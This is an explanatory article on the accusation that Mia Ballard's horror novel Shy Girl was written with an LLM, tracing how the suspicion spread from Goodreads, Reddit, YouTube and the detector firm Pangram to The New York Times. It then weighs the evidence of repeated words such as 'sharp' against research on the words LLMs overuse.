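# The signs in the prose of Mia Ballard's Shy Girl that were cited as evidence of AI writing

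## The novel, its two editions and the accusation

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel that the American poet and fiction writer Mia Ballard self-published in early 2025. Hachette, a major trade publisher, bought the rights, published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. By then readers were accusing Ballard of writing it with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one on March 19, 2026, a day after The New York Times approached the company with what the newspaper considered evidence of AI use. Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance who edited the self-published edition used it without her knowledge; no court has ruled on either account.

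Gia, the narrator, is a thirty-year-old with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has lost her accounting job and faces eviction. On a "sugar dating" website, where people with money pay for company, she meets Nathan, who offers to clear her debts if she will live as his pet dog. For eight hours a day she is to wear a collar, drink from a bowl and sleep in a cage, and then she may go home. Instead, Nathan keeps her prisoner for seven years, during which she grows fur, claws and fangs. When he offers to release her, she kills him and leaves on all fours for the wilderness. Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement* pitched the book as "fem-gore" for fans of *Nightbitch*, Rachel Yoder's novel about a mother who thinks she is becoming a dog.

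The plot offers another possible explanation for the prose. The narrator, Gia, has OCD and is turning into an animal, which gives a writer reasons to repeat words and describe ordinary things strangely. At least one reader considered this kind of explanation before suspecting AI. In a September 2025 review on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, they wondered whether Ballard had broken lines off mid-sentence on purpose to show Gia losing her mind.

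### The editions

News reports date the self-published edition to February 2025, but the *Shy Girl* listing on NetGalley, a site through which publishers give reviewers advance copies, gives March 1 as the official date for a 237-page paperback. The difference matters little because reviews of advance copies had appeared on Goodreads by the end of January. It is unclear whether there was only one self-published text. Below its review of the novel, Publishers Weekly's *Shy Girl* (2026) lists a 248-page paperback whose ISBN matches neither NetGalley's listing nor the American edition, and Ballard has spoken of "early versions" of the book.

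Goodreads reviewers of the self-published edition complained during 2025 of typos, bizarre formatting and repeated phrases, and one took the book for a draft. Jezebel's *The Book Publishing World Is Discovering That AI Is Already Inside* (2026) described a post in which Ballard seemingly admitted taking the cover image from a painting by the artist Whyn Lewis, after finding it cropped on Pinterest. Jezebel counted this against Ballard's truthfulness, but it is not evidence of who wrote the prose. Ballard's edition went off sale once Hachette decided to publish the book, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

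Wildfire, an imprint of Hachette's British arm, published its edition on November 6, 2025. NetGalley lists this version at 352 pages, with a bonus chapter and a short story called "Harold". Most of the increase from 237 pages is probably due to layout, since the American edition was also to have new chapters and an extra story, and Publishers Weekly listed it at 256 pages.

How much Wildfire changed the existing sentences matters more, but there is only Ballard's word and an informed guess to go on. In a YouTube comment reproduced in The Daily Dot's *The book is dead*, Ballard wrote that the formatting and editing faults people were pointing out are not in the traditionally published edition. The novelist Lincoln Michel, who claimed no inside knowledge, suspected in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* that Hachette UK had done little beyond a copyedit and a proofread,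 because publishers who buy a self-published success want it out before demand fades. If both are right, the Wildfire edition has cleaner spelling and much the same prose, so an overused simile probably appears in both editions, while a typo may appear in only one. That could explain why early reviewers complained of glaring typos while Jezebel, summarizing a long YouTube review, described the book as almost free of spelling mistakes.

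Orbit, Hachette's science fiction and fantasy division, bought the North American rights from Wildfire. Some reports name Orbit as the American publisher and others name Run for It. Both are right, because Run for It is a horror imprint within Orbit (Publishers Weekly, *Orbit Launches Horror Imprint*).

Sources disagree on the publication date. Orbit announced the book for April 2026, and the *Shy Girl* catalogue entry at Arlington Heights Memorial Library in Illinois gives April 7. The German retailer jpc's *Shy Girl* page gives April 21. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026), a digest of the Times and Wall Street Journal reports, gives May 19, and The Washington Times also lists May. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), written after the cancellation, still gives April. Most likely,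 Orbit postponed the book, perhaps twice, and some catalogues and newsrooms didn't update the date.

### Sales and ratings

The Wildfire edition sold about 1,800 print copies in Britain, according to the data company NielsenIQ BookData. That figure excludes e-books and any copies Ballard sold herself. When Hachette dropped the novel, it had more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads. Its average was 3.51 stars according to Amy Cavender's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*, and 3.52 according to The Independent's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*.

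Two months earlier, around the middle of January 2026, the Goodreads page had 4,120 ratings with an average of 3.77, and two-thirds of them were four or five stars. The average had fallen to about 3.5 by the time the total passed 4,900, so the roughly 800 new ratings must have averaged little more than two stars, assuming that few people changed or deleted old ones. The accusation was spreading fast in those weeks, and many of the new ratings were probably reactions to the alleged use of AI. The final average is therefore a poor measure of what readers who didn't suspect AI thought of the prose.

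On January 10, 2026, two reviewers posted opposing opinions of advance copies. One gave the novel five stars and completely disagreed with people who said it felt AI-generated. The other, an editor, was "quite certain" that ChatGPT had written it and stopped reading before the end.

### LLMs, tells and detectors

An LLM writes text one piece of a word at a time. It computes a probability for each piece that might follow the text so far, picks one (usually one of the likelier ones), adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of writing, and developers then adjust them with further training so that the answers suit users. A person can give an LLM a premise and ask for a chapter, or paste in a finished chapter and ask the LLM to rewrite it in more poetic language.

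A tell is a feature of a text that readers take as a sign that an LLM wrote it. Jezebel's examples from *Shy Girl* include the word "sharp", silences that "stretch", and things that come in threes. Cavender quoted a sentence from the prologue: "I wear a pink dress, the kind that promises softness and delivers none." In the next lines the dress is "brittle" and the narrator's socks are "a whisper of innocence", and Cavender asked whether anyone really thinks about clothes this way. Ballard is a poet, and poets write like this deliberately, even if perhaps nobody thinks like this while getting dressed. The description also fits stiff tulle, which scratches.

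The example is fair because it shows why people react to a tell and why a single tell is weak evidence. LLMs learned their habits from human writing, as The Daily Dot noted of lists and em dashes. A habit is therefore evidence of AI writing only to the extent that LLMs show it more often than comparable human writers do.

A detector is software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text, or how much of it. Its makers typically train it on many passages that they know to be human or machine-written, so that it can classify new ones. The main detector in this dispute belongs to a company called Pangram. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* reported that a test of the novel by Pangram's founder, Max Spero, suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. That figure is an estimate of how much of the text AI generated, not of the chance that Ballard used AI. The software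 analyzes only the finished text, so it cannot identify who produced it.

### Three different claims

People who say *Shy Girl* "is AI" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

One version of the accusation is that an LLM drafted the book. A person supplied the premise and perhaps an outline, and the program wrote the scenes. This is what the editor on Goodreads meant, and what Ballard most directly denies.

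It is also possible that a person wrote the book and an LLM then reworded it. Ballard gave an explanation of this kind in the YouTube comment, saying that the person who edited the self-published edition had changed a lot of the wording and "may have run parts of it through an AI tool". This is easily confused with the charge that an LLM drafted the book. Michel, for example, writes at the start of the post that Hachette cancelled the novel "because the author used LLMs to write the book", and later that Ballard "seems to have basically confessed" in that comment. But Ballard conceded there only that someone else may have reworded parts of the text with AI, and flatly denied having written the book with it.

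The remaining claim is that the book is badly written, which can be true whether a person or an AI wrote it. Publishers Weekly reviewed the American edition on January 27, 2026, when the accusation was already public, and called the novel "lackluster" and short on depth without mentioning AI. Michel, who also thought the book was bad, pointed out that plenty of bad human writing sells. Jezebel responded to the suspicion that the accusers are merely describing poor prose by saying that LLM fiction has distinctive tells. That argument works only for features that are more common in LLM prose than in poor human prose. Identifying them requires comparing *Shy Girl* with other hurried, overwritten, self-published horror rather than with good novels.

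If a program rewrites every sentence of a chapter, most of the words come from the program, but the events still come from the author. A reader who has only the result may be unable to tell whether the program drafted the chapter or reworded it. Different chapters could also have been written in different ways. Natalie Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, found no final consensus about how the book was written and no definitive statement from Hachette on the claims.

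A dated early draft in plainer language would strongly support Ballard's account. The Wildfire edition may offer a weaker test, because its bonus chapter and "Harold" were new to readers. If Ballard wrote them after the disputed edit and nobody ran them through an AI tool, they should lack the signs of AI writing that the editor supposedly introduced. If they show the same signs at the same rate, that would count against her account, though it could also mean that her natural style resembles ChatGPT's.

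## How the suspicion spread from readers to the press

Readers of the self-published edition were the first people known to have suspected AI. Most of the early Goodreads complaints about typos and repetition don't mention AI, but on June 1, 2025, one reader wrote that "it read like AI wrote most of it!" On July 24, another wrote that they were "pretty sure this was AI generated or smth". Neither explained what made the prose seem machine-written.

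These dates are probably reliable, because Goodreads appears to change the date on a review when the reviewer edits it. For example, the self-described editor who reviewed an advance copy on January 10, 2026 later added a note about a YouTube video, and the review is now dated January 22. A review still dated 2025 has probably not changed since that date.

The suspicion may have begun before June. In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, Thad McIlroy (2026), the publishing consultant who took the story to The New York Times, dated the first accusations to five or six months before Hachette announced the book. Counting back from the American announcement on July 30, 2025, that means January or February, when the book had barely come out. A YouTube comment by Ballard, which The Daily Dot reproduced, gives this some support. She wrote that the accusations began after the same person had edited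 both a novella, since withdrawn, and "early versions" of *Shy Girl*. She didn't say when, so June 1 remains the earliest date that anyone can check.

### The painting on the cover

The cover caused more trouble than the prose in 2025. It showed a dog from Whyn Lewis's painting *Dreamer*, which Ballard had no permission to use. According to litlaughluv, in *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, Lewis asked Ballard to take the book off all retail sites around the time Hachette announced its edition. Many readers assumed this was why the book had vanished from Amazon, and some withdrew their recommendations.

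By late August, Reddit users were discussing the resemblance between the cover and the painting. On September 5, a Goodreads reviewer posted a long comparison of the two, after writing to Lewis and getting no reply.

The fullest explanation comes from a request for legal advice posted online. litlaughluv quoted it but warned that nobody has proved Ballard wrote it. The person who posted the request said they had found the picture already altered and had expected only a few people to read the book. They said the publisher had considered approaching the artist but decided to change the cover instead, and that Lewis was now asking them to disclose all royalties.

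It is unclear whether the artist, Lewis, was paid. Two Goodreads reviewers wrote in January 2026 that the artist had been compensated, while Whitney Foster wrote in *Tried by Algorithm* that Hachette neither credited nor paid Lewis. Both could be true if Ballard paid. The new covers look a good deal like the painting, and thedreydossier, in *91 Percent Human*, accused Hachette of carefully recreating its mood without involving the artist.

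The dispute affected how people later talked about the prose. Of the reviews shown on the novel's main Goodreads page, ten dated 2026 mention AI, and eight of those also mention the cover. One reader who had enjoyed the book "immensely" and called its cover beautiful now gives it one star, because Ballard was "caught stealing cover art and possibly using ai". Another lowered their rating for the same two reasons and decided to get rid of Ballard's first novel, *Sugar*, as well, asking who could say that it wasn't AI too.

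The story also changed as people passed it on. After giving up on the advance copy, the self-described editor looked into Ballard and reported that she had been "found to be using AI for cover art", though the documented complaint was about a stolen painting.

### The Reddit post and the video

The accusation reached a mass audience in January 2026, when a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor posted a long explanation of why *Shy Girl* read like the work of an LLM. The thread drew more than 300 comments. The Daily Dot credits this user with raising the allegation first, although the Goodreads remarks of June and July came earlier, without a detailed argument. The user said they had learned the habits of ChatGPT and similar programs through long exposure, and they relied on a combination of signs, none of which would have been enough alone. They called the book the "first public, big,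 *obvious* AI novel", but wrote that if it wasn't AI, Ballard was "a terrible writer". Foster pointed out that the user was anonymous and that nobody could check their credentials.

The post is hard to date, but January 2026 fits the evidence best. In the passage that Foster quotes, the user is disgusted that a huge publisher has already published the novel in the UK, which Wildfire didn't do until November 6, 2025. The podcaster Heather Roberts places the post at the same time as the YouTube video. Wall dates it to mid-2025, and McIlroy recalls that in early February 2026 a contact sent him a link to "a year-old Reddit thread", which would be older still. Wall and McIlroy may have had other threads in mind.

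It is also unclear who wrote the post. Wall's summary of it includes two complaints, about an adjective before almost every noun and about similes for actions, that the editor on Goodreads made in nearly the same words. One person may have written both, or Wall may have conflated them, so they shouldn't be counted as two editors independently reaching the same verdict.

The video, "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop", comes from frankie's shelf, a YouTube channel that reviews books. Jezebel dates it to mid-January, thedreydossier to January 18 and McIlroy to January 19. Time zones may explain the one-day difference. Ken Whyte's publishing newsletter, SHuSH, gives January 29 in the issue *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, but that can't be right, because a Goodreads reviewer was already citing the video on January 20.

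In a video lasting two hours and forty minutes, Frankie goes through the novel line by line, collecting repeated words, odd similes and passages that make no sense. chandlerks, in *Dog Eat Dog*, admired the "deep familiarity" with the text but disagreed with some of the conclusions, and noted that the video turns to the larger questions about AI only at the end. Some people did not see the earlier evidence, and the editor on Goodreads recommended the last 20 or 30 minutes to those in a hurry.

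It isn't certain which edition Frankie read. Ballard assumed in a comment under the video that it was the self-published one, but the clean spelling Frankie remarked on seems more typical of Wildfire's edition.

The video had passed a million views before the Times wrote about the book, and had about 1.2 million in March. By January 29, a reviewer whose endorsement appears on the cover had seen "upwards of ten videos" about possible AI writing in the book. The reviewer had read the self-published edition a year earlier and had not suspected AI, having never knowingly read AI writing.

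People also looked for evidence outside the novel, and decided that ChatGPT had written Ballard's answers in an interview on the website Bookstr. litlaughluv agreed, citing the repeated "it's not X, it's Y" construction, but said the answers don't sound like the book. The interview is weak evidence that the novel was AI-written, because a novelist might use ChatGPT to answer interview questions and still write their own novels. And if the answers had sounded like the book, accusers could have used that against Ballard too.

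Some of the reaction was abusive. A Goodreads reviewer who had given the book one star added a note on February 6 asking people to stop sending racial slurs to Ballard, who is Black. litlaughluv also describes many racist and sexist comments, a lot of them unrelated to AI.

### From Pangram to The New York Times

Max Spero posted Pangram's 78% score on X on January 22 or 23, a few days after the video. He had heard of the claims about the book and decided to test the full text, according to Alexandra Alter's New York Times article, which is excerpted on the blog reallyducksoup. The post drew only 2,125 views and 17 likes, according to thedreydossier's *The Shy Girl AI Scandal Is Way Worse*. The same newsletter noticed that the tested file carried the web address of a piracy site.

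McIlroy heard about the book at the beginning of February from an account executive at Pangram, who mentioned the online allegations while discussing other publishing matters with him. McIlroy asked Jane Friedman, who writes a newsletter on the book business, whether the story was already well known. A video about the book had an enormous audience among readers, but Friedman wasn't following the story and said it had been "floating in (her) periphery".

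McIlroy then obtained a digital copy through a friend in Austria and sent it to Pangram, whose score matched Spero's. Two other detection services also classified the text as AI-generated. McIlroy also compared the two editions, which few of the accusers are known to have done. He borrowed the self-published one through a San Francisco library and found that Wildfire had copyedited the text as well as adding the bonus material. He gave no examples of the edits, but his description supports Michel's guess about how little Hachette had done.

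Because he was an industry consultant, McIlroy couldn't write the story for the Times himself, so an editor there assigned it to Alter. They first exchanged emails on February 6, and McIlroy answered questions for about five weeks while urging the newspaper to publish before the American release. He didn't approach Ballard because he could find no contact details, and asking Hachette for them would have alerted the company. The Times itself ran passages through several detection tools, and Alter reported patterns such as gaps in logic and melodramatic adjectives.

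The Times approached Hachette on Wednesday, March 18. Foster and thedreydossier both give the date as March 19, but the Times's own report, which SHuSH quotes, says Hachette pulled the book on Thursday (March 19), "a day after" the approach. Ballard told thedreydossier that the Times first contacted her on the 19th. If so, her publisher knew about the article a day before she did.

McIlroy complained afterwards that the Times had obscured his part in the story. Whyte, a friend of his, agreed and thought the coverage gave the impression that Pangram and the newspaper had taken the initiative. The omission also matters because readers of the Times couldn't tell that the tip had come from somebody whose job was selling the detector, or that the consultant who passed it on had known Spero for a couple of years.

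thedreydossier calls this route "a pipeline", while stopping short of claiming that anyone planned it. The newsletter also recalls that in 2024 the book distributor Ingram pulled one of McIlroy's own books after automated filters flagged it as AI-generated, then restored it within days of his complaining on LinkedIn. McIlroy had therefore seen what a detector could do to an author. He does write that detection reports should serve "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

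*Growing AI Scandal With Careers At Stake* (2026), on the blog seeknomore, describes a pattern in which "the crowd suspects a problem, then Pangram validates the suspicion" and sells the solution. It also argues that Pangram's detector works much better than people assume. Pangram stood to gain from the publicity, and its employee's tip probably explains why the Times took up the story when it did. But the company didn't invent the accusation, since the Goodreads remarks, the Reddit post and most likely the video all came before Spero's test.

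### Had the readers already made up their minds?

Foster, who openly writes with AI tools, thinks readers reached a verdict before they had the evidence, and describes the process as "a community confirming what it had already decided". In Foster's account, the cover dispute had marked Ballard as someone who takes shortcuts even before anyone mentioned AI. People then asked whether each new item fitted the suspicion, which was much easier to answer than whether the suspicion was true. They believed an anonymous editor because the editor agreed with them, and they came to see a million views as a consensus. Foster argues that this process couldn't have cleared Ballard if she were innocent, but doesn't claim that she is.

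Readers were calling the book AI-generated in June and July 2025, before the public argument about the cover, which seems to have started in late August. The editor on Goodreads had already judged the prose before learning about the painting. A reader who had complained of repeated phrases in March 2025 wrote the following January that the video "goes over all of my gripes", but still didn't accuse Ballard of using AI. At least some people noticed the repetition without looking for signs of AI.

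Foster is much more convincing about events from January on. The suspicion of *Sugar* and the search through the interview both look like confirmation bias. So does the reaction of a reader who had disliked the novel's plot and characters and, after the cancellation, attributed its faults to AI, writing "no wonder this book was so fucking bad". That reader's original review had complained that the heroine turns down a job and barely tries to escape, plot choices a human novelist could easily have made.

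Whyte takes a far kinder view of the same readers. Whyte calls Frankie, who read the book more carefully than its publisher did, the "real hero" of the affair. Whyte quotes the novel's first two paragraphs and can't imagine an editor at a major house wanting more. Whyte's explanation in SHuSH is that big publishers increasingly buy whatever is already selling on Amazon or popular on TikTok, leaving others to judge the books.

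McIlroy's comparison complicates this a little, since a copyedit means that someone working for Hachette did read every sentence. But a copyeditor looks for errors and inconsistencies, and may not feel entitled to ask where the manuscript came from. Whyte seems right that a YouTube reviewer examined the prose more thoroughly than anyone else did in public.

Another advantage of a detailed reading, which Foster passes over quickly, is that other people can check it. Anyone with a copy of the book can count how often a word appears, regardless of who first pointed it out or what that person thought of Ballard. The published descriptions of the video mention no comparison with similar human writing, so it seems to lack one. *Sugar* would have been an obvious choice, because Ballard says it had a different editor and never drew these accusations.

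### How many separate judgments?

The number of accusers matters less than how many of them judged the book independently. Suppose a reader is three times as likely to call a novel AI-written when it is as when it isn't. Two independent accusations would then multiply the odds that the novel is AI-written by nine, and ten would multiply them by about 59,000. If nine of the ten accusers are repeating the first, the odds only triple. A full calculation would also include the readers who noticed nothing, although their silence is weak evidence if they weren't looking for AI.

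On the main Goodreads page, two of the thirteen reviews dated 2025 mention AI, compared with ten of the thirteen dated 2026. One of those ten is a five-star review that rejects the idea. Goodreads chooses which reviews to display, so these aren't a fair sample of the more than 2,000 on the site, but such a large increase is hard to attribute to chance. By 2026 people had heard different things about the book, though its text had barely changed.

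The two judgments from the summer of 2025 and the editor's on Goodreads, which came before the video, are the most likely to be independent. Even the editor may have already heard the AI claim, because the five-star reviewer was answering it that same day. The Reddit post and the video each rest on a close reading, but they appeared so close together that one may have prompted the other. Reviewers who cite the video add almost nothing to it. Spero chose the book because of the accusations, though rumors can't change a detector's score the way they can change a reader's opinion. McIlroy's scan mostly repeated Spero's, and the Times started from McIlroy's tip before running its own tests.

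That leaves perhaps half a dozen at least partly independent judgments among the many thousands of people who came to believe the charge. Those judgments would still be strong evidence if any errors in them were unrelated, but the errors were probably related, because people who look for AI writing tend to look for the same features, and they were all reading the same prose. If Ballard's own style happens to resemble ChatGPT's, readers who had never heard of one another could all have made the same mistake.

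## Repeated words and stock phrases

Much of the alleged resemblance to ChatGPT is in the novel's vocabulary. The New York Times reported that readers were criticizing its "repetitive phrasing", according to Miller's Book Review's *Bookish Diversions*. The frankie's shelf video objected to the constant use of the word "sharp", according to The Post's *‘Shy Girl’ controversy indicative of the future of AI in publishing* (2026).

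Jezebel gives the most examples. The narrator describes clothing, a man's voice and the weather as "sharp". Silence "stretches", "is loud" and "wraps like a noose" several times each. The narrator also often describes things as humming.

Some of these repetitions are better evidence than others. Silences that "stretch" were common in popular fiction long before LLMs existed, and any thriller writer might use the phrase twice. A silence that wraps like a noose is much rarer, and a writer who remembered using the image once would probably avoid using it again. "Sharp" is so ordinary that nobody would notice it ten times in a novel, so that complaint depends entirely on how often the word appears.

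### Counting "sharp"

Published counts of the word "sharp" differ. *A Light at the End of the Slop Tunnel, Part I*, a student newspaper column by Franchi, gives 159 uses in 237 pages. A Reddit user quoted by The Daily Dot gives 186 and specifies that this is "just the word sharp". Jezebel says "hundreds". None of them explains the counting method.

The counts of 159 and 186 could differ only because of how the searches were done. Searching an e-book for "sharp" also finds "sharply", "sharper" and "sharpen", unless the search is limited to whole words. If 27 of the 186 hits were longer words like these, both counts could come from the same file. The Reddit user excluded synonyms but may not have considered words such as "sharply".

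The counts may also come from different editions, since Wildfire added a chapter and a short story. At Franchi's rate, 27 more uses would take about 10,000 more words, which is a lot for one chapter and one story but not impossible. "Hundreds" means at least 200 and is probably an exaggeration. Jezebel also writes that the word apparently can't be avoided on any page, which can't be literally true, since Franchi's count averages two uses every three pages. If those uses fell at random, about half the pages would have none.

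A rate per thousand words allows comparison with other books. Assuming 250 words a page, the book's 237 pages hold about 59,000 words, so 159 uses is a rate of 2.7 per thousand words and 186 uses is 3.1. Goodreads lists a 2025 paperback at 247 pages, which would lower both rates by only 4%.

Arlington Heights Memorial Library's catalogue lists an unabridged audiobook of 6 hours, 34 minutes and 34 seconds, which gives a separate estimate of the length. At 150 words a minute, that is also about 59,000 words. The close match is partly luck, because narrators read at different speeds. At 140 to 170 words a minute, the length would be between 55,000 and 67,000 words and the rate between 2.4 and 3.4 per thousand. The recording may also include material that the self-published edition lacked. Hachette Australia lists its own audiobook at exactly ten hours, which looks like a placeholder. If that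 figure were accurate, the rate would fall to about two per thousand.

### How unusual the rate is

"Sharp" occurs in *Shy Girl* roughly 2,700 to 3,100 times per million words, or about three times per thousand. Very few words are that common. Lancaster University's UCREL language research centre publishes word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large collection of late twentieth-century English. In the corpus's imaginative writing, the possessive ending in words like "dog's" occurs 4,694 times per million words, so "sharp" is about three-fifths as common in *Shy Girl* as that ending is in ordinary fiction.

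The people who published counts of "sharp" in *Shy Girl* gave none for any other book. If novels average 100 uses per million words, which is only a guess, a novel of this length would contain six, and *Shy Girl* would have 27 to 31 times as many. Even if the average were 500 per million, or about 30 uses in a book this long, *Shy Girl* would have five or six times as many. The novel almost certainly uses the word far more than most, but the exact multiple is unknown.

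That multiple compares one book with an average, and individual writers can be far from the average, so it isn't a likelihood ratio. Every novel also has a most overused word. Frankie went looking for repetition and found "sharp", but an equally determined reader of another novel might have found "pale" or "suddenly". A fair test would find the most overused descriptive word in each of several hundred human-written novels and count how many are as extreme as "sharp" is here. The finding would be suggestive if one in fifty were, but would mean little if one in five were.

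Nor are 159 uses 159 pieces of evidence. A single cause, whether a writer's habit or an LLM's, could produce all of them.

### Why LLMs have favourite words

An LLM that only predicted text wouldn't strongly favour particular words. If 5% of the passages in its training data that contain "his voice is" continue with "sharp", a good predictor gives "sharp" a probability of about 5% after that phrase. If the LLM then picks words according to those probabilities, it will write "sharp" about as often as people do.

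LLM products often raise the odds of choosing words that are already likely, which makes the text more coherent and less varied. At one common setting, a word that was three times as likely as another becomes nearly five times as likely.

Later training probably matters more. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and adjust the LLM to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small LLM from Meta, from before and after this training. They had both versions continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the later one 51.4 times. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human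 authors did in the real second halves.

The two versions also differed in other training, so Juzek and Ward tested directly whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire for this task. Participants chose between two versions of an abstract, one with more of the suspect words. Of the 4,039 choices left after the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% favoured the version with more of those words.

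Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs. Their regression accounts for this and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only one and a half standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily be chance. The before-and-after comparison is the stronger part of the paper.

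Even a preference that small could matter, because training can amplify it. In the standard theory of preference training, the new probability of a text is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r measures how much people like the text and β sets how closely the LLM must stick to its earlier behaviour. A preference of 52.4% to 47.6% corresponds to a difference in r of about 0.096. If β is 0.1, a common choice, the preferred text becomes about 2.6 times as likely, relative to its rival, as it was before. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a taste too weak for raters to notice can become a habit that readers do notice.

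The words an LLM overuses would be especially noticeable in a novel. People typically use an LLM to write a long book in pieces. If a request leaves out the earlier chapters, the LLM has no record of the phrases in them and may well repeat them. Including the chapters doesn't necessarily help, because the LLM is then continuing text that already contains the repetitions, which can make further repetition even more likely.

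### Overused words in LLM fiction

Several research groups have measured this in fiction. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had each LLM they studied write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts. They dropped small words like "against" before counting phrases, then divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B, a small LLM from Google, used "voice trembling slightly" 731 times as often as the human writers did, "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often, and the name Elara 85,513 times as often.

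The single-word ratios are less impressive than they look because the human baseline was a general frequency list rather than fiction. "Stammered" was 2,043 times as common in Gemma's stories as in that list, but the word seldom appears in news articles and encyclopedias. The phrase ratios are more relevant because Paech and colleagues compared phrases with amateur stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books.

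A better baseline for novels comes from Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They asked four LLMs 5,000 times each for a story, with no further instructions, and compared the results with 2,700 contemporary English novels. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the LLM stories, and more than half the stories had a lighthouse. Some of the rates, per million words, were:

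| Word | LLM stories | Published novels | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 900 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 550 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 8 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 7 |

The enormous ratios belong to words that novelists rarely use, because a common word can't reach them. If "sharp" normally occurs 100 times per million words, a ratio of 1,000 would make it a tenth of the text. A ratio of 30 is therefore already very high for an everyday adjective.

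Hamilton and Mimno also looked for the source of the habit in OLMo 3, an LLM whose training data is public. The 11 words were rare in the web pages it learned from, and they appeared in 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in later training. They were more common in the preference and reward stages (8.0% and 10.9% of stories) than in the stage where the LLM imitates example answers (3.0%). "Elias" was still about 46 times as frequent in the LLM stories as in those training stories. The researchers suspect that training steers LLMs away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and so toward harmless stories about lighthouse keepers, but they didn't test this.

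The main characters of *Shy Girl* are Gia, Nathan, Kennedy, Turtle and Cupcake, none of which is among the three names in Hamilton and Mimno's list of 11 words. This is mild evidence against somebody having typed "write a horror novel" and accepted the output. It barely helps determine whether somebody supplied the names and plot and had an LLM write the sentences.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) measures repetition without starting from a list of suspicious words. In samples of about eight million words each, the LLM text contained 46,260 different words and the human text 122,758. Of all four-word sequences, 69% were distinct in the LLM text and 89% in the human text. This method would suit *Shy Girl* because the person counting can't choose which words to count. The samples would have to be the same length, though, since longer texts repeat more.

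There is also some evidence that LLMs favor references to quietness and humming. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Read quotes a writer who asked an LLM for a story about a party. The story included "the soft hum of distant conversation" and a "quiet gap within the noise". An essay about pebbles by the same LLM used "quiet" ten times in 759 words, more than four times the rate of "sharp" in *Shy Girl*, though one short essay is a small sample.

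*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) compares fiction by four LLMs with human fiction and finds that the LLMs write more "perceived space", roughly places as a character senses them, and less space in which characters act. A loud silence or a humming light seems to count as perceived space, but the study classified descriptions of space and didn't count such phrases. The setting could also explain these descriptions, since a narrator locked in a windowless room can do little except perceive it.

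These studies support the general claim that LLMs overuse certain words and phrases, but none of them gives a rate for "sharp". Reviewers also had *Shy Girl* by the end of January 2025, before Gemma 3 and all four LLMs in Hamilton and Mimno's study were released. Paech and colleagues found that different families of LLMs overuse different words, and the words may also vary with the subject of the story. Testing the claim about "sharp" would require measuring how often the LLMs available in 2024 used the word when asked for first-person horror.

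### Pet words and a captive narrator

Human writers also overuse favorite words, often without noticing until an editor points them out. Ballard says she couldn't afford a professional editor and relied on a member of her writing group, who encouraged her to "lean more poetic". A hurried writer trying to sound poetic might well use the same adjective repeatedly.

People can also pick up an LLM's vocabulary without using one to write. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks after its release. That finding doesn't show that "sharp" spread in the same way.

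The plot must also account for some of the repetition. Claws, fangs and a scene in which Nathan pulls out one of Gia's teeth are all reasons to use "sharp", and captivity is a reason to mention silence. But Jezebel's examples of "sharp" describe clothing, a voice and the weather, which the plot doesn't require to be sharp. Even if a third of the uses described teeth, claws and blades, the remaining 106 to 124 would come to about two per thousand words.

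Anyone with the book could check how much of the repetition is due to captivity. According to chandlerks, the first 95 pages, almost half the book, cover a few days before the section headed "Year One". If captivity explains the vocabulary, "sharp" and "silence" should be much rarer in those pages. If the repetition is meant to convey Gia's OCD or her transformation, it should also change as she does, but chandlerks found that the language doesn't shift with her state of mind and that the OCD stops mattering once she becomes a dog. That counts against the repetition being deliberate, though an inexperienced human novelist could also fail to vary the voice.

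chandlerks, who thinks an LLM wrote most of the prose, didn't much notice the word patterns while reading. The repetition may be easier to count than to feel, or regular exposure to AI prose may have dulled the effect, as chandlerks suspects.

### A comparison that would help

Ballard's first novel, *Sugar*, could show whether the repetition is Ballard's own habit. The Daily Dot reproduces a post by a reader who gave up on *Sugar* because it seemed unedited and spelled Farrah Fawcett's name "Farah Faucet". The careless spelling suggests that the text is close to what Ballard typed, which makes the novel more useful as a comparison.

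If *Sugar* also uses "sharp" two or three times per thousand words, the word is probably Ballard's own habit and shouldn't count as evidence that an LLM wrote *Shy Girl*. Someone who suspects that an LLM wrote *Sugar* too might not accept this comparison, so anything Ballard published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be a better sample. If the word is rare in *Sugar*, the difference could mean that an LLM drafted *Shy Girl*, that an editor used one, or that Ballard was deliberately trying for a more poetic style.

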